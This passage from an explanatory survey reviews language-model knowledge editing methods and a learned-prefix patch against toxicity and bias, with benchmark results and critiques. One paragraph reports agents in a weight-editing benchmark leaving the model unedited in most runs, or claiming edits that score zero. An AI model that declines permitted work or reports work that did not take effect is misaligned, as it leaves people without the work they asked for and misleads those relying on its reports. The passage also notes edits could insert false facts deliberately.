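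Methods in the ROME family have had the same problem. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Robust Large Language Model Editing* (2025) reports that GPT-2 XL, after being edited with AlphaEdit, gave the new answer to 95.2% of directly edited questions. On questions that combined an edited fact with others, it scored 24.7%, slightly below the unedited model's 25.1%.

He, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe three reasons why edited models fail questions that build on an edited fact in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*. To name the prime minister's spouse, a model has to retrieve the prime minister and then look up that person's spouse. If the edit is in a late layer, the new name may arrive after the layers that could have done the second lookup. Edits in late layers also carry over poorly to new wordings. Finally, the edited model tends to give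 the edited fact itself, so it might answer "Rishi Sunak" when asked for Sunak's wife.

Their remedy, Redundant Editing, repeats the edit. Accuracy on two-step questions rose by at least 15.5 percentage points, which they describe as a 96% increase, so it must have gone from about 16% to about 32%. The edited model's language became somewhat less natural, and the model became more likely to change other facts. Redundant Editing also doesn't target the third cause, which is common. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) found that ROME and MEMIT over-applied the new answer to the edited subject in more than half of cases, in every model it tested.

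Developers can also edit a fact together with related facts. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) did this for 200 chains of two to four facts. Its relative improvement over the best earlier method was 9.4% on average and 15.8% on the longest chains. The test counts an edit as successful if the new answer is more probable than the old one, but the model may still write something else. Someone also has to list the related facts in advance, which is feasible for a prime minister's family but not for everything that follows from a corrected fact.

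Liu and colleagues used simpler questions to test 2,000 edits made with each of nine methods. One edit changed the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English. The edited models tended to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", as intended, but they also tended to add "English" after "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". They often gave the same answer even when the edit had stated that her mother tongue was not English. Liu and colleagues conclude that the edits link a name to a word regardless of the sentence around them.

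The claim that every method fails completely on all four datasets is too strong. On three of them, edited versions of Llama-3 completed the negated sentence with the new answer 52 to 89% of the time, but on the fourth they did so only 4 to 8% of the time. The main results also lack a baseline for how often an unedited model completes a negated sentence with its usual answer.

The true-or-false test is harder to dismiss. After edits with MEMIT, Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B gave the new answer to 93.4% of the questions in one dataset. When Liu and colleagues put the same answers into statements and asked whether they were true, the model labeled only 37.3% of them true. Someone who had their date of birth corrected this way could get the right date from the model in one conversation and have it labeled false in the next.

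### Free-form answers in *The Mirage of Model Editing*

Early tests of editing overstated how well it works, and Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured by how much in *The Mirage of Model Editing*. They built a benchmark called QAEdit from 19,249 questions in three public datasets, and tried to correct the ones that each model had got wrong. This is closer to repairing a real hallucination than making the deliberately false edits in CounterFact. They applied each edit separately to the original model, then scored the result both by the usual method and under realistic conditions. The table gives the success rates for Llama-2-7b-chat.

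| | Usual scoring | Realistic scoring |
|---|---|---|
| FT-M, a form of fine-tuning | 100% | 61.1% |
| MEND | 94.2% | 33.3% |
| ROME | 95.5% | 58.5% |
| MEMIT | 92.9% | 55.2% |
| GRACE | 98.3% | 1.2% |
| WISE | 99.8% | 21.6% |

The average falls from about 97% to 38.5%. Four differences between the tests explain the drop:

- The usual test repeats the question exactly as it was in the edit. The realistic one adds an instruction about the task, as a deployed system would.
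- In the usual test, the model receives the correct beginning of the answer at every step, a practice known as teacher forcing. If the answer is "Horacio Coppola" and the model starts with "Henri", it still gets "Horacio" before it has to produce the next word.
- The usual test cuts the answer off at the length of the correct one.
- It also gives credit for partly matching words, while the realistic test has another language model judge the whole answer.

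Yang and colleagues found that teacher forcing and the cut-off inflated the results most. For Llama-3-8B edited with ROME and given a plain question, success fell from 95.4% to 47.8% when they let the model finish its answer. One edited model correctly answered "April 1st" to a question about April Fools' Day and then added that the day ends at noon on April 2nd. Others repeated the right name over and over. It is fair to count these as failures even though the correction took hold, because users read the whole answer.

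GRACE's results also cast doubt on the MEMOIR comparison. GRACE scores almost 100% on edited questions both in that comparison and under the usual scoring, but close to zero under realistic conditions, so MEMOIR's scores may also fall if its model has to write complete answers.

### Thousands of edits in sequence

Mitchell expected a widely used model to need hundreds or thousands of updates a day. Yang and colleagues made 1,000 corrections one after another, again with realistic scoring. Across three models, an average of 40.5% of corrections succeeded with FT-M, compared with about 3% for the other five methods. On average, the edited models preserved only 21.3% of their answers to unrelated questions. GRACE preserved all of them, but hardly any of its corrections worked.

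The researchers also split 100 corrections into five batches and applied them one batch at a time with MEMIT. The corrections in the first batch worked well initially but deteriorated with each later batch, and the later batches were less successful from the start. The small example above suggests that this happens because every edit changes the values of overlapping keys, which eventually include the keys of earlier edits.

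Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), members of the same group, then found a fault in how researchers had been fine-tuning. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, they point out that editing studies usually trained a model on one correction until it had memorised it, then moved on to the next, whereas ordinary training goes through the whole list several times. Switching to repeated passes through the list raised FT-M's success on 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8B from 75.3% to 99.7%. They also switched to small batches, which preserved more of the model's general abilities, and changed only one well-chosen part of the network, usually a single matrix. They call the resulting method LocFT-BF.

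They compared it with newer methods, including the one in *UltraEdit* (2025). *UltraEdit* reports that its method improves as edits accumulate, up to a point, because it keeps rescaling its measurements of the model's internal activity. The table gives the share of free-form answers that were correct after 3,000 edits from zsRE, an established set of factual questions.

| | Llama-3-8B, edited | Llama-3-8B, rephrased | Qwen2.5-7B, edited | Qwen2.5-7B, rephrased |
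|---|---|---|---|---|
| WISE | 4.2% | 3.5% | 7.7% | 5.2% |
| MEMIT | 26.2% | 23.3% | 39.6% | 32.1% |
| AlphaEdit | 64.5% | 40.6% | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| UltraEdit | 34.9% | 22.7% | 40.1% | 19.8% |
| RLEdit | 66.7% | 59.4% | 54.6% | 47.6% |
| LocFT-BF | 99.0% | 75.8% | 98.9% | 74.4% |

In the largest test, LocFT-BF made 100,000 edits to a Qwen model with 72 billion weights. The model answered 99.8% of the edited questions correctly and 57.6% of the rephrased ones, and its average score on general benchmarks fell only from 64.8% to 62.5%. This is the strongest reply to the *Mirage* results. LocFT-BF goes back to ordinary training on a small part of the model. When a new correction arrives, the developer adds it to the list and retrains on the whole list, which is practical because each edit takes less than a second.

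The gap between 99.8% and 57.6% is a serious weakness in live use, since users rarely repeat the wording of a correction. On CounterFact, where the test puts irrelevant text before the question, LocFT-BF scored only 11.8% with Qwen2.5-7B. Yang and colleagues expect more varied training examples to help, and they got large gains when they used them. Their main tests don't cover related facts or negated sentences, so it is unclear whether LocFT-BF avoids the failures that Liu and colleagues found.

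Several papers from 2026 still change the weights directly and report that their methods hold up better over many edits. *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026) enforces each edit and each protected fact only approximately. Its method was stable for 10,000 edits, but only on models with 7 to 8 billion weights. *BetaEdit* (2026) modifies AlphaEdit and reports 90.3% success after 5,000 CounterFact edits to Qwen3-4B, where AlphaEdit fell to zero. MEMIT scored 85.3% in the same test, though it had failed completely in the MEMOIR comparison. Results differ so much between models and set-ups that a developer has to test a method on the model it will be used on rather than rely on a published score.

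AI agents can now attempt such edits. *How Much Weight Can Your LLM Bench?* (November 2026) is a benchmark in which agents must change the weights of an open model. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol made a change in every run that its provider did not refuse, while Claude Haiku 5.5 returned the model unedited in 67% of its runs. MiniMax-M2.7, an open model, nearly always changed something, but 84% of its edits scored zero. So an agent's report that it has edited a model is not evidence that the edit works.

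### Evidence of commercial use

There seems to be no public evidence that any company corrects facts in a commercial chatbot with ROME or its successors. The published experiments use open models, mostly small and now old. The closest commercial example is OpenAI's statement to the Canadian regulators that it may fine-tune a model to correct a false claim about a person, but OpenAI gave no details of the method. Companies could be editing models without announcing it, since users can't see changes to the weights.

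*Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) warns that edited models may over-apply new facts, contradict themselves after conflicting updates, or hallucinate more if nobody has verified the update. It recommends verification, monitoring and responsible oversight for live use. Editing methods would also let someone insert a false statement on purpose. A company with a working search tool can supply a new fact without taking these risks, although the old fact stays in the model's weights.

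### A learned prefix against toxicity and bias

Model editing needs a subject and a right answer, and a bias usually has neither. Mitchell also wanted to edit attitudes, for example to make a model that was consistently negative about vaccines a little more positive, but thought this was less clear-cut than updating a fact. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) try to change such tendencies with a patch, a learned prefix of 50 virtual tokens that goes in front of the user's text.

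For Llama-2-7B, each virtual token consists of 4,096 numbers, so the patch has 204,800 numbers, or about 0.003% of the model's parameters. Training adjusts only these and leaves the weights alone. In the first stage, the patched model learns to reproduce a safer model's answers word by word. The second stage, direct preference optimisation, uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, a preferred one from the safer model and a rejected one from the original. Training minimises

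loss = −log σ(β × (gain for preferred answer − gain for rejected answer))

The gain is how much the patch raises an answer's log probability, β sets the strength of the effect, and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the patch makes the safe answer more likely relative to the unsafe one. Both stages are necessary because imitation alone left toxicity close to its original level, and preference training alone reduced it but damaged the text.

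The researchers compared the patch with a short written instruction, such as "Generate safe responses." To test toxicity, they generated 25 replies to each prompt and counted the prompts that led to at least one toxic reply. To test bias, they measured how many sentences contained gendered words such as "he" or "her", and rated the gap between the probabilities of male and female words from 0 to 1. To test refusals, they made 320 harmful requests.

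| | Original | Written instruction | Patch | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, Llama-2-7B | 99.2% | 83.1% | 12.5% | 46.7% |
| Toxicity, Llama-3-8B | 98.3% | 89.1% | 45.8% | 35.8% |
| Gendered sentences, Llama-2-7B | 29% | 28% | 1% | 0% |
| Gendered sentences, Vicuna-13B | 33% | 32% | 0% | 0% |
| Unequal probabilities, Vicuna-13B | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Unsafe answers, Mistral-7B | 70.0% | 57.4% | 0% | 0% |

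The patch did much better than the written instruction on nearly every measure. The toxicity patch also worked on prompts it had not been trained for, where it reduced Llama-2's toxic rate from 84.2% to 5.8%. LoRA, a method that adds small trainable matrices inside the model, reduced average toxicity by 73%, slightly more than the patch's 69%. But LoRA needed about 200 times as many parameters and slowed the model by 24%, compared with 2.5% for the patch.

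### What the patch leaves unsolved

The bias results are weaker than they look. After the patch, Vicuna-13B stopped writing gendered words, but its probabilities for male and female words were almost as unbalanced as before. Like the goblin instruction, the patch hid the bias without removing it. The measure also counts every "she" as bias, even when the word refers to someone's sister.

Sample answers suggest that the patched model avoided gendered words by giving the same bland description of a friend instead of responding to the prompt. One prompt began "My friend likes gray color, and" and another began "My friend likes collecting, and". The patched Vicuna-7B replied to both that the friend "is very social and outgoing" and continued with the same sentences about learning, travel and a sense of humour.

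Fluency also fell in some cases. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and lower values usually mean more fluent writing. Llama-3-8B's perplexity rose from 8.0 to 14.4 with the toxicity patch, compared with 9.5 for the safer model.

The refusal test didn't measure how often the patched models turned down harmless requests. A patch that refused everything would also get a perfect score of 0% on harmful requests, so the test needs a second list of harmless questions that a model should still answer.

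It is also uncertain how much the patch reduces toxicity. The toxic rate for Llama-2-7B with its patch is 12.5% in the main results, 18.3% in a comparison of different safer models, and 43% in an experiment with several patches. All three are far below the original 99%.

Combining patches worked badly, although Arif and colleagues describe them as composable. When they averaged a toxicity patch and a bias patch, the toxic rate went back to 100%. Placing a newly trained bias patch next to the toxicity patch gave a toxic rate of 83%. The best compromise was to train one patch on toxicity first and then on bias, mixing some of the toxicity examples back in. This kept gendered sentences down to 3%, but the bias training partly undid the toxicity repair, raising the toxic rate from 43% to 58%.

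### Delivered as a patch, made by training

A vendor can distribute a learned prefix much like a software update. The file for Llama-2-7B is 4.71 megabytes, compared with about 13 gigabytes for the full model, so a vendor could send it to customers with slow connections or little storage. Removing the prefix restores the original model exactly, whereas the operator needs a copy of the old weights to undo a ROME edit.

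The file's contents still come from training. The toxicity patch took 1,079 examples and about 1.7 hours on a graphics processor, compared with the 96 hours Arif and colleagues estimate for the safer model. Like a training-time fix, the patch can change a general tendency that no list of forbidden words would cover, but its side effects are hard to predict. Anyone can read an instruction about goblins and guess what it will do, but a reviewer can't tell what the patch will do by reading its 204,800 numbers and has to test it.

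A patch is also specific to the model it was trained for, so a new version of the model needs a new patch. The vendor can reuse the safer model to train it, and that model can come from a different family. When Arif and colleagues used answers from the multilingual model Aya-23 to train a patch for Llama-2, the toxic rate was 8.3%, lower than with Llama-2's own safer version. They needed only text from Aya, but training the patch requires access to Llama's internal calculations, and using it requires inserting numbers where users normally enter words. A shop that rents a model through an ordinary API can do neither, and would have to ask the vendor to install the patch.
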